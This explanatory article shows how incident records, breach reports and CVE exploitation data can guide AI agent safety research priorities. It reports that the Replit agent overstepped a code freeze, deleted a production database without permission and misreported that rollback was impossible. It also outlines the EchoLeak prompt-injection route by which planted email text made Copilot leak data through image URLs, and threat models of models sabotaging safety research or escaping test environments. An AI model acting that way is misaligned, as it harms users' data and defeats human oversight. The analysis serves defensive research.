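# Setting AI Agent Safety Research Priorities with Incident Data

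## What it means for research to follow recorded harm

AI agents are AI systems that act through tools or delegated authority as well as producing text. They edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages. Safety researchers study how these systems cause harm and how to prevent it, but there are far more possible dangers than any one group can study. Records of past harm can help them choose which to work on. Computer security has kept such records for decades. The public record for agents is new and selective, and its entries can differ greatly, as two events from the summer of 2025 show.

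### The Replit deletion and EchoLeak

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code for an application the user describes in ordinary language. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. The agent deleted data anyway, and Fortune (2025) reported that the loss covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's output. According to heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission after the database appeared empty, and later that no rollback was possible. Lemkin recovered the data by trying a rollback himself.

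The loss was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise, the application was a demo, though it held real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. Part of the cause was outside the model. Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and live operation, so an agent working on a draft could reach the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by rolling out separate databases, and Replit's documentation now describes this as the normal setup.

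A month earlier, on 11 June 2025, the start-up Aim Security had published an attack it called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. It relied on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, and the planted text causes it to write confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's program then fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

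No customer is known to have been harmed by the Microsoft Copilot flaw. Aim's researchers found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and repaired the product before Aim published, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to the attack, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them.

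### Harm, capability and threat models

The Replit deletion is a case of realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. EchoLeak is a case of demonstrated capability, meaning that someone has shown a failure or attack to be possible but no real party was harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public agent events, opens with these two cases to draw the distinction.

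A paper's wording can obscure the difference between a demonstrated attack and recorded harm. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and describe it as causing concrete data theft, but their timeline notes that nobody had found attackers using it. The flaw was in a real product, but the only people known to have run the attack were the researchers who discovered it. Anyone counting cases of harm from titles and abstracts would wrongly include EchoLeak.

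The two events also differ in whether an attack was involved. The Replit deletion was a no-adversary failure, because nobody had attacked or manipulated the agent that caused the harm. Whether an event involves an adversary is separate from whether harm occurs. If the Replit agent had lacked permission to carry out its command, the event would have been a near miss but still a no-adversary failure. If a criminal had found EchoLeak before Aim did, the same attack could have produced realised harm.

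Researchers organise their work around threat models, which state who or what might cause harm, with what access and aims, and by what route. In an adversarial threat model, someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. Reddy and Gujral describe one for EchoLeak. The attacker wants sensitive information from an organisation's internal files or messages, but has no login or insider help and can only send emails or documents. The victim is an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot for something, and whose Copilot can read their mail and files. This level of detail helps defenders because they can try to remove each condition the attack depends on. For instance, if Copilot stops mixing outside email with internal files, the attacker can no longer use this route.

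A threat model is speculative if nobody has yet observed the harm it describes in the field, however strong the argument for it. For example, Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview describes how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, such as by altering the results of safety research. An adversarial threat model can be speculative too. Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak most people regarded prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical.

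Experiments can also make a threat model less speculative. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents its case studies as "concrete anchor points" for abstract threat models, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change. Behaviour like that in a test scenario demonstrates a capability, but it is not a recorded case of someone being harmed.

### Terms from computer security

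The terms "incident" and "breach" come from computer security. An incident is a single event in which a system harmed somebody, or in which its safeguards failed in a way that could have done so. A breach is a security incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Neither of the 2025 events was a breach, because the Replit agent destroyed data without disclosing it to an outsider, and EchoLeak has no confirmed disclosure of a customer's data. A research agenda based only on breach counts would therefore miss both.

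A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, and exploitation is an attacker's use of a vulnerability against a real target. The identifier doesn't indicate how severe the vulnerability is or whether attackers have used it. Other organizations make those judgements, and they may disagree. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public entry for EchoLeak, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST, the US standards agency. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation, so a flaw can be rated critical and have no known victims. The Replit deletion doesn't fit naturally in a list of software vulnerabilities, because the agent used access it already had.

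Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Suppose ten users report that an agent deleted their files. That is one deletion per thousand sessions if the agent ran 10,000 sessions, but one per million if it ran ten million, and a research group might reasonably react to the two rates in opposite ways. Public reports of agent failures seldom include exposure, so an incident like the Replit deletion can be counted but not converted into a rate.

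### Who reports an incident

Operators, developers, researchers, victims and journalists, among others, can bring an incident to light. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, while the developer built the agent's model. An incident counts as operator-reported when the operator disclosed it.

These roles are hard to separate in the Replit case. Heise identifies the underlying model as Claude 4 Sonnet, which makes Anthropic the developer. Replit ran the agent as a service, and Lemkin was the customer who gave it work and bore the loss. On that reading, a victim reported the incident and the operator replied, which fits the opening of Masad's public statement, reproduced by NDTV, "We saw Jason's post." But Lemkin was arguably the operator too, since the agent was working on his project and under his instructions. A record that allows only one label cannot show that he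 may have been both victim and operator.

Who reports an incident matters because each party sees a different part of it. A victim sees the loss first and often misjudges its size. Lemkin announced on 18 July that the agent had deleted the entire database, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post from the next day saying the rollback had worked after all. The Stack, which was more sceptical, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's Masad could add that an agent working in development had reached the production database, which a customer would have had difficulty establishing. An operator usually has the logs and permission settings and knows about near misses that never affected a customer, but it also has the strongest commercial reason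 to keep quiet about them.

Errors then enter the databases that researchers use to count incidents. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives "permanent data loss" as part of its reason for classing the event as an incident. Lemkin's own post contradicts this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which rests on five press reports, is more accurate. It lists significant data loss but also notes that the agent had wrongly ruled out a rollback, which delayed recovery. Anyone who used the OECD entry to estimate how often agents permanently destroy data would include a loss that Lemkin reversed within about a day.

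Researchers' reports are biased in a different way, because researchers find what they look for. EchoLeak became public because Aim's team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and Aim sells protection against such attacks. The finding is still sound, since Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw. But the number of known attacks depends heavily on how many skilled people are searching and which products they search.

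### The choice facing a research group

A research group could spend its next year on failures that operators report, attacks that researchers can build, or harms that theory predicts. In the summer of 2025, these choices would have led to quite different work. A group that followed reported failures would have studied permissions, recovery and how agents come to override instructions. One that followed buildable attacks would have studied prompt injection. A group that followed theory might have asked whether a capable model could quietly corrupt the research meant to check it.

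Harm that has already happened clearly deserves attention, because nobody has to argue that it is possible. But the size of a recorded harm does not determine how much research it needs. Replit's main remedy was to separate two databases, which is ordinary engineering practice. This did not solve the harder problem of an agent acting against an explicit instruction.

Attacks pose the opposite problem. If defensive research succeeds, the harm it prevents never enters the record, so a group that funded only work on realised harm would have given the discovery of EchoLeak no credit. Gruss argued to Goldman that the underlying flaw, agents handling trusted and untrusted data together, affects far more than Copilot. If that is right, waiting for victims would have been a poor way to learn about it. Yet researchers can build many more attacks than criminals will use, and they can't tell from a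 working demonstration whether criminals will use that one.

Researchers can use theory to study harms so severe that nobody should wait for a first case. But events correct theory-based priorities the least, and a group can spend years working on a danger that never arrives without learning that it was wrong.

Comparing two fractions can make the choice of research priorities less a matter of taste. A category's research share is the fraction of papers about it, and its harm share is the fraction of recorded harm that falls in it. In an invented example, 60 of 100 papers on agent safety deal with prompt injection and 10 of 100 recorded harms come from it, so its research share is 60% and its harm share is 10%. A gap that large could mean that researchers are neglecting other problems, that their defences are working, or that the record is missing most of the attacks.

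The question became pressing in autumn 2026, when laboratories began to disclose large numbers of unintended agent actions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered six reports that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) attributed its figure to unnamed sources, and most of those incidents were not known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) likewise described cases with minimal real-world impact. People setting research agendas had previously had few reports to go on, and now had to decide how much weight to give thousands of mostly harmless ones.

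### Why computer security is the comparison

Computer security is a natural field for comparison because it has decades of both research papers and data on harm. Breach reports describe what went wrong in organisations, exploitation data identifies which vulnerabilities attackers used, and publication counts show where researchers spent their effort. Researchers can use these records to check whether attention followed harm and, where it did not, ask why. Agent safety has nothing comparable yet. The method of comparison applies well to agent safety, but the findings apply less well, for two reasons.

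Most recorded harm in security comes from human attackers, who try another route when defenders close one. A breach count therefore partly measures which defences were weakest at the time. In a failure with no adversary, such as the Replit deletion, nobody is looking for another opening, so a good fix may keep working. However, an agent that keeps trying routes until one works can defeat a fix much as an attacker would. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models that got out of test environments through openings their developers had not intended, while working on tasks their developers had set.

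The other difference is that agents' abilities change within months. Data about a vulnerability in an old program can remain useful for years, because the vulnerability stays the same until someone patches it. The Replit agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet in July 2025, and Mills reported that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by September 2026. A group that chose a year-long project because of the Replit deletion would have delivered its results to people running different models, which could do different things unasked.

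## Comparing security research with breach reports

The arithmetic for comparing research share with harm share is simple, but choosing the categories and deciding what to count as harm are difficult because either choice can reverse the result.

### The procedure

The comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the categories before looking at the counts, so that nobody can draw the boundaries to produce a particular gap. Each paper and each harm should fit exactly one category, with a leftover category for whatever fits none.
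2. Count the papers on each topic, for a stated period and a stated set of conferences or journals.
3. Count the harm of each kind, from a stated source and in a stated unit, such as breaches or dollars.
4. Map the research topics and the kinds of harm onto the fixed categories. Papers and breach records come with their own labels, so someone has to write down which labels belong together. Then divide each category's count by the total to get its research share and its harm share.
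5. Compare the shares.

Two measures are useful for the last step. The first is a ratio for a single category, its research share r divided by its harm share h. A ratio above 1 means that the category has a larger share of the papers than of the harm, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. The ratio is undefined when a category has no recorded harm, and it is unreliable when the harm count is very small. For example, a second recorded breach roughly halves the ratio of a category that had only one.

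For the whole field, the total mismatch D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

D = ½ × (|r₁ − h₁| + |r₂ − h₂| + … + |rₙ − hₙ|)

D is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. It equals the smallest fraction of papers that would have to change category for the shares to match. The factor of one half corrects for counting each misplaced paper twice, once as a surplus in its own category and once as a shortage in another.

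The following table uses invented figures for 200 papers and 1,000 breaches.

| Category | Papers | Research share | Breaches | Harm share | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 100 | 50% | 300 | 30% | 1.67 | +20 |
| Phishing | 20 | 10% | 250 | 25% | 0.40 | −15 |
| Stolen passwords | 30 | 15% | 350 | 35% | 0.43 | −20 |
| Insider misuse | 50 | 25% | 100 | 10% | 2.50 | +15 |

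The absolute differences add up to 70 percentage points, and D is half of that, or 0.35. For the 200 papers to match the distribution of harm, 70 of them would have to be about something else.

Now suppose someone merges phishing and stolen passwords into one category for attacks on people and their logins. It has 25% of the papers and 60% of the breaches, and D stays at 0.35. If they instead merge software flaws and stolen passwords into a category called "ways into a system", it has 65% of both the papers and the breaches. Its ratio is 1, and D falls to 0.15, although the papers and breaches have not changed.

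Merging two categories never raises D. If both have too many papers, or both too few, D stays the same. If one has too many and the other too few, D falls by the smaller of the two gaps. Splitting a category can raise D but never lowers it, so a study with 100 fine categories will tend to find a larger mismatch than a study of the same field with five. A value of D therefore means little without its list of categories, and two values are comparable only if the lists are the same.

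### Counting the papers

In *Four decades of security and privacy research*, Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026) counted the papers at 11 highly ranked security conferences from 1980 to 2023. They collected 14,968 publications and kept the 13,134 full papers whose abstracts they could retrieve. Yearly output grew from 19 papers at the start to 1,548 at the end.

There were too many papers to sort by hand, so the researchers used a topic model, which is software that groups documents by content without a predefined list of subjects. The model, BERTopic, converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups papers with similar numbers into topics. The result depends on the settings, so the researchers trained more than 12,000 versions and looked for one with a reasonable number of topics, words that belonged together within each topic, and few unassigned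 papers. The version they chose has 100 topics and leaves 188 papers unassigned. ChatGPT turned each topic's keywords into a readable name, and two of the researchers corrected the names.

Three of the researchers then read a sample of papers and judged that the assigned topic fitted about 85% of them. They did not check whether another topic would have fitted better, so the share of papers assigned to the best topic may be lower.

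In 2023 the largest topic was side-channel attacks on processors, with 78 papers. These attacks work out secret data from physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes. Blockchain security had 75 papers, and adversarial attacks on neural networks, which use inputs altered to make an AI system misjudge them, had 70. Each topic made up only about 5% of the year's papers, and the gaps between them are too small to matter given the labelling errors. Demir and colleagues also combined five topics on the security of machine learning, including attacks on language models and on voice-controlled systems. These had 173 papers in total, or 11% of the year's papers, which made machine learning the largest area by a wide margin. The leading subject in 2023 therefore depends on whether these five topics are counted as one.

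The decline in phishing research that Demir and colleagues report may partly or wholly be a decline in research on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They fitted a straight line to each topic's yearly paper count and list phishing and web applications as the two fastest-declining topics of 2014 to 2018, each losing about two papers a year. That list labels phishing as topic 2, but topic 2 in their full list is botnet detection, and the full list has no phishing topic. Readers therefore can't work out phishing's share of research from the published tables. The researchers have released their data and code, so someone who needs the figure could search the abstracts.

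The count leaves out a good deal of research. Demir and colleagues excluded journals, cryptography conferences and conferences that had only recently taken up security. The count also omits work that companies publish on their own websites. Each paper gets a single topic, so a study of phishing messages that install malware counts under phishing or malware, but not both. Broad subjects such as privacy and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software) may not show up as topics, because the model tends to split them into narrower ones.

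### Counting the breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the 19th edition of a yearly study that classifies breaches by how they happened. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, gets most of its breach records from others. Almost a hundred organisations contribute, including forensic investigators, cyber insurers and law enforcement bodies such as the FBI's complaint centre. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 incidents, which are events that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches. The victims were organisations in 145 countries.

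Verizon's analysts translate every record into a common vocabulary that covers who acted, what they did, what they affected and what damage resulted. They then group the records in several ways, including by pattern and by entry route. A pattern is a common type of attack or mistake. "System intrusion", for instance, covers attacks with many steps, including most ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. An entry route is the first thing an attacker did to get in.

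Verizon's figures for entry routes exclude breaches that began with an employee's mistake or an insider's misuse of access. Attackers started 31% of the remaining breaches by exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition. Phishing started 16%, the abuse of login credentials 13%, and pretexting 6%. In pretexting, the attacker deceives someone with an invented story, often in a live conversation.

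The report's percentages depend on whether they cover only the entry route or every step of an attack. Stolen or misused credentials were the entry route in 13% of breaches, but attackers used them at some point in 39%, often after getting in by another route. Counting every step would therefore triple the harm share for a research group studying passwords. Counting this way also lets one breach appear under several headings, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Someone calculating D has to either assign each breach to one heading or divide every figure by the inflated total, which gives complicated attacks extra weight.

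The sample is also uneven. Verizon describes it as a sample of convenience, made up of the breaches its contributors happened to see. It is more likely to include breaches that become public than those that stay secret, and ransomware may be over-represented because samples of it are so plentiful. The 31% is a share of only those breaches whose entry route is known. Because the breach count includes only organisations that have had a breach, the figure is no guide to how likely an attack is. To estimate that, an analyst would also need data on exposure, including the organisations that attackers tried and failed to enter.

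### Matching topics to breaches

The mapping step requires most of the judgement, because researchers' topics tend to describe technologies while Verizon's categories describe what attackers did. Some topics are easy to map. The 117 papers on password security and guessing in Demir and colleagues' data belong with credential abuse. The 142 papers on fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs, belong with the exploitation of vulnerabilities, even though fuzzing is meant to find flaws before an attacker does.

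Other topics don't clearly match any breach category. If an attacker used a processor side channel in a breach, Verizon might record it as an exploited vulnerability, but the published categories do not separate it from a flaw in a web server. Blockchain and attacks on neural networks present the same problem. An analyst can put such topics in a leftover category with no recorded harm or drop them from the comparison. The three largest topics of 2023 had 223 papers, or 14% of the year's total. If they go into a category with no harm, D is at least 0.14, however well researchers divided the rest of their effort. If the analyst drops them, the result leaves out that part of the mismatch. It is better to calculate D both ways and publish both results.

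Demir and colleagues criticise the attention researchers gave to blockchain. They argue that many worked on it from 2019 to 2021 because of grants and prestige, although the technology never had a relevant impact outside cryptocurrencies. They may be right, but their evidence is about how useful blockchains are, and they did not compare the papers with any record of losses. That comparison would need a harm category for stolen cryptocurrency, which Verizon's named patterns do not include.

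Verizon excludes incidents that affected individuals unless it can tie them to an organisation's loss, so some harm cannot appear in its breach count. In Demir and colleagues' data, 639 papers are about network anonymity, location privacy or the tracking of people across websites. Much of this work protects people from surveillance, including surveillance by companies whose systems are working as intended. An analyst who concluded from Verizon's figures that nobody needs this research would be using the wrong harm data.

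Analysts also need to match the dates. Demir and colleagues' set of papers ends in 2023, and the breaches in Verizon's latest report begin in November 2024, so comparing them can test whether researchers had prepared for the later breaches. To test whether researchers respond to harm, an analyst should compare the papers with breaches from a few years earlier, since a project takes time to fund, carry out and publish.

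### When the harm figures jump

A research agenda that matches the harm record one year can look wrong the next, even if nobody changes it. Suppose a funder had divided 100 projects according to the previous edition's shares of entry routes, with 20 on exploited vulnerabilities, 22 on credential abuse, 16 on phishing and 42 on everything else. D was then 0. The 2026 shares are 31%, 13%, 16% and 40%, so D is now 0.11. The ratio for vulnerabilities has fallen from 1 to 0.65 and the ratio for credentials has risen from 1 to 1.7, so the funder seems to be neglecting vulnerabilities and overspending on credentials.

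Part of this change comes from the way Verizon counts. In the 2026 edition, Verizon tracks pretexting as an entry route for the first time, and the new category includes some breaches that would have gone under credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%. Using that figure and leaving the vulnerability and phishing figures unchanged, the funder's ratio for credentials is 1.4 and D is still 0.11. Verizon also added contributors this year and collected more records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. If those campaigns relied on software flaws more than other breaches did, the wider collection accounts for some of the rise from 20% to 31%.

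It probably does not account for all of it, because Verizon had already seen vulnerability exploitation growing since its 2024 edition. The funder therefore has some reason to shift projects towards vulnerabilities, but not to move exactly 11. Work begun after the 2026 edition will be based on breaches from 2024 and 2025 but will produce results in 2027 or later. A safer approach is to treat the harm share as a range, here from 20% to 31%, and ask whether the same projects would be worth funding at either end.

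The differences between industries are larger than the change between years. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), the share of breaches that began with vulnerability exploitation was 20% in healthcare, 22% in finance, 38% in manufacturing and 42% in retail. Last year's overall figure would still be right for a group doing research for hospitals, but even the new one would be too low for a group working for retailers.

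The patterns have moved further than the entry routes. These are the shares of breaches that Verizon gives for its last three editions:

| Pattern | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System intrusion | 36% | 53% | 61% |
| Social engineering | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Basic web application attacks | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Miscellaneous errors | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Privilege misuse | 8% | 7% | 3% |

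The formula for D also works for two sets of harm shares. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions it gives about 0.27, so an agenda that matched the older figures perfectly would have had more than a quarter of its projects in the wrong place two years later. (The 2025 column adds up to 107%, which means that some breaches counted under more than one pattern.)

Errors fell from 25% of breaches to 8%, but this does not show that people are making fewer errors. A category's share falls whenever the other categories grow faster, and Verizon has been adding ransomware cases in large numbers. The number of error breaches among a stable group of contributors would be a better basis for deciding whether to stop studying misconfigured databases and misdirected emails.

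### Breaches or incidents

Whether researchers seem to be wasting their time can depend on whether we count breaches or incidents. Hive Systems, a US company that sells cybersecurity services, has published several editions of a study comparing the causes of attacks with the attention they receive. In the 2022 edition, according to Mission Critical's *Study finds troubling perception gap in data breach awareness and coverage*, almost three-quarters of academic publications were about denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic. Denial of service accounted for about 1% of breaches that year. Its share of publications was therefore around 75 times its share of breaches, and academics appeared to have chosen almost the least important subject.

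Two years later, Hive Systems' *The Cyber Attack Perception Problem* (2024) reached a quite different conclusion. It compared newspapers, internet searches and academic work with Verizon's 2024 report and found that academic publications came closest to the distribution of incidents. Denial of service made up about 60% of those incidents. Combining the 2022 research share with the 2024 incident share gives a ratio of about 1.25. This ratio is only illustrative because it mixes two years, but no plausible correction would bring it back to anywhere near 75.

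A breach requires disclosure of data, and an attacker who takes a hospital's booking system offline for a day discloses none, however much trouble this causes. The definition therefore nearly guarantees a figure as low as 1%, which is no evidence that denial of service is harmless. Counting breaches instead of incidents also raises the share of other categories. System intrusion was 36% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition but only 16% of incidents, according to Hive Systems' *New Study Reveals Widening Gap Between Cyber Attack Causes and Public Perception*.

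Incidents are still not the better unit, because counting them gives a brief flood of traffic the same weight as the theft of a million medical records. Verizon also requires less detail for denial-of-service attacks than for most other incidents, which makes them easier to count. Denial of service's share of incidents can also change quickly. In the 2026 edition, more than two-thirds of incidents were breaches, and denial of service is rarely a breach, so it can hardly have exceeded about 30% of incidents. Academics who kept writing about it as much as before would have gone from the closest match to a poor one because Verizon's mix of records changed.

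Hive's figures for research are weak evidence in any case. Its staff compiled search terms for each of Verizon's eight patterns, used Google to search the academic site scite.ai for them, and counted the results. Such a search can pick up a paper that only mentions denial of service in passing. Hive then divided each count by the total for all eight patterns, so the total excluded any paper on encryption or privacy that matched none of the terms. Hive says its data are a convenience sample and its findings may not be representative. It also discovered that a mistake in its searches had led it to report, for two years, a large but nonexistent difference between two newspapers' coverage of denial of service.

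In Demir and colleagues' data, by contrast, only 218 of 13,134 papers (under 2%) have denial of service as their topic. The two counts cover different years and publications, and one assigns each paper a single topic while the other counts search results. Still, a research share of 75% in one and under 2% in the other means that "academia" is too vague a term for this comparison. Demir and colleagues' figure is the better one for judging whether leading security conferences neglect or favour denial of service. It is close to denial of service's 1% share of breaches but far below its 60% share of incidents. Measured against incidents, the leading conferences seem to neglect the subject, even though Hive found that academics wrote about it more than any other.

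Hive's results also depended on how it measured attention. When it counted citations to earlier work on each subject instead of papers published, denial of service was level with system intrusion. Citation counts give more weight to older and more influential work than paper counts do. Recent papers are usually the better guide for choosing new projects, since they show what other groups are working on now.

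### Counting money

A third option is to weight each event by what it cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. Insurers had recorded losses for 38,181 of them. Half of those cost more than $83,000, a tenth cost more than $920,000, and the top 2.5% cost more than $5 million.

When losses are this uneven, a few cases can determine the ranking. Software supply chain incidents, in which malicious code or a serious bug in one supplier's product affects its customers, were only 2% of claims. But their median cost was about $253,000, three times the overall median of $83,000, and the most expensive 2.5% of them cost more than $100 million each. One loss of $100 million equals about 1,200 losses of $83,000. Supply chain incidents would therefore get very little attention in a research agenda based on the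 number of claims, but a few disasters could put them near the top of one based on total dollars.

The same happens with types of loss. Business interruption, meaning money lost because a business could not operate, appeared in about 10% of the claims but made up about 22% of the losses. Investigation and repair costs appeared in almost 70% of claims but made up about 29% of losses. If a tenth of all papers were about keeping systems running during an attack, the ratio for business interruption would be 1 by number of claims and 0.45 by money lost.

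Ranking incident types by median cost instead of total cost gives less weight to a few huge claims, but it can change the order. Among claims for business interruption, Verizon found that incidents at suppliers and other third parties cost more than ransomware in the median case, while ransomware cost more in the most expensive tenth of cases. A group that wants to help a typical victim would therefore prioritize third-party incidents, and a group concerned with the worst outcomes would prioritize ransomware. Neither aim follows from the figures alone, so a group should choose its aim before it looks at the ranking.

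Insurance data also have gaps. They cover only insured organisations and insured losses. Verizon's totals leave out damage to reputation and claims below the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Many of the largest recorded losses stop at the policy's limit, so the real cost was higher. Figures for recent years are also incomplete, because lawsuits can take years. Compensation and penalties owed to outsiders fell from 11% of losses in 2023 to 4% in 2024, but much of the 2024 amount may not have been recorded yet. The fall probably reflects this delay, so it is a weak reason to do less research on the legal consequences of breaches.

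Measuring losses in dollars also gives more weight to large victims. The median claim was about $38,000 for businesses with revenue under $25 million and about $283,000 for those with revenue over $250 million. But the small businesses lost more relative to their revenue. In the worst 2.5% of cases, they lost over 7% of a year's revenue, while the equivalent figure for larger companies was no more than 2%. A research group that ranks problems by total dollars will therefore tend to work on large companies' problems, even if a smaller loss is more likely to put a small company out of business.

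## What exploitation data says about vulnerability research

Verizon's breach figures put every exploited vulnerability in one category, so they can't help anyone choose between kinds of vulnerability. More detailed records exist. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE identifier, which appears both in research papers and in lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. In principle, a funder could look up every CVE that researchers have reported and see which ones attackers later exploited. But the funder would first need to know what each list records and who keeps it.

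### From discovery to breach

A vulnerability can pass through six stages. Someone finds it, a numbering authority gives it a CVE identifier, someone publishes code that exploits it, a security company detects attackers trying to use it, CISA adds it to a catalogue of exploited flaws, and an attacker uses it in a breach. Few flaws are ever used in a breach, and the order of the stages varies. Attackers exploit some flaws before the vendor knows about them, and these "zero-days" may get a CVE identifier only because somebody noticed the attacks.

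Nobody can count how many vulnerabilities people discover, because a company can fix a flaw in its own product without telling anyone, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

CVEs are public and easier to count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a site that tallies the same records, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., 2025) describes how these counts can be higher or lower than the number of real flaws. Software companies that number flaws in their own products may withhold a CVE to protect their reputation. For products that no company covers, an authority of last resort such as the non-profit MITRE assigns the number, often with little or no checking.

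Published exploit code is harder to count. Empirical Security trains a model to predict exploitation. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) gives no total for published exploit code, but describes a classifier that finds it in public repositories. A search like this misses code that attackers keep private and can pick up code that doesn't work.

Security companies observe exploitation through sensors on their customers' networks. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, and Empirical Security's *Performance* page gives a total of more than 19,000 known exploited CVEs. A failed attempt still counts as exploitation. Sensors detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognise, on the networks where they are installed. Other observers get different totals. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* lists 1,307 exploited flaws from the Shadowserver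 Foundation, which watches decoy computers around the world, and 2,804 from the provider Previdian. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of CVEs at about 1.4%.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue has a stricter test. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created it, called for reliable evidence that an attacker was using the exploit against real organisations. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), the flaw must also have a CVE, affect systems relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a patch or workaround. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* showed 1,814 entries in early December 2026, about half a percent of all CVEs. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions from January to 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. CISA can't list a flaw if it never hears of the attacks, and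 it may leave out flaws in products that US agencies don't use, even if they are widely exploited.

Forensic investigators and insurers see the breaches. Verizon reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, but that doesn't show how many flaws were involved, because attackers can use a single flaw in thousands of breaches. The closest thing to a count of flaws used in breaches comes from CISA, which marks the KEV entries it knows ransomware gangs have used. KBY Technologies found the mark on 28 of the 324 additions. That is a minimum, because attackers also steal data without ransomware.

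These counts cover different sets of flaws, so dividing one by another doesn't give the odds that a flaw moves to the next stage. The 100,222 CVEs are all from 2026, but the monthly 12,000 includes flaws of any age, and the 324 KEV additions include some from 2008.

### Predicting exploitation

Defenders would like to know in advance which few flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a daily score, which estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against it in the next 30 days. If the scores are accurate, about five in every hundred flaws with a score of 0.05 will show such activity in that time.

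The developers know whether attackers later exploited each flaw in the training data. They train the model with gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model uses about 1,400 signals, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. These include whether an attacker can reach the flaw remotely, whether the flaw lets the attacker run code, and whether exploit code is public.

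The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 by its technical characteristics, such as how much control a successful attacker would gain. It doesn't measure whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so EchoLeak could have a critical rating and no known victims.

EPSS does not take into account whether attackers have already used a flaw. When its developers tried including this information, the model gave low scores to almost every flaw without a record of attacks, and so became worse at predicting new attacks. Leaving it out makes EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers are known to have used. The developers advise people who have evidence of exploitation to rely on that evidence instead of the score.

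Mell and Spring, who worked at NIST and CISA, used past EPSS scores to estimate how many flaws attackers had already exploited. They call their metric LEV, for likely exploited vulnerabilities. If p₁, p₂ and so on are a flaw's scores at the start of each 30-day period since its publication, then:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The product is the probability that nobody observed exploitation in any period, so 1 minus the product is the probability that somebody observed it in at least one. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. One WordPress plugin flaw never scored above 0.16 in 20 periods, but its LEV was 0.70.

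Adding up the LEV of every flaw gives the expected number that attackers have exploited. In January 2025, this was 1,006 of the 66,125 CVEs published since March 2023, or 1.5%. The share was 4.7% starting from February 2022, 8.7% starting from April 2021, and 14.6%, or 39,925 flaws, when every CVE was included. Attackers have had longer to exploit older flaws, but the early versions of EPSS were also less accurate.

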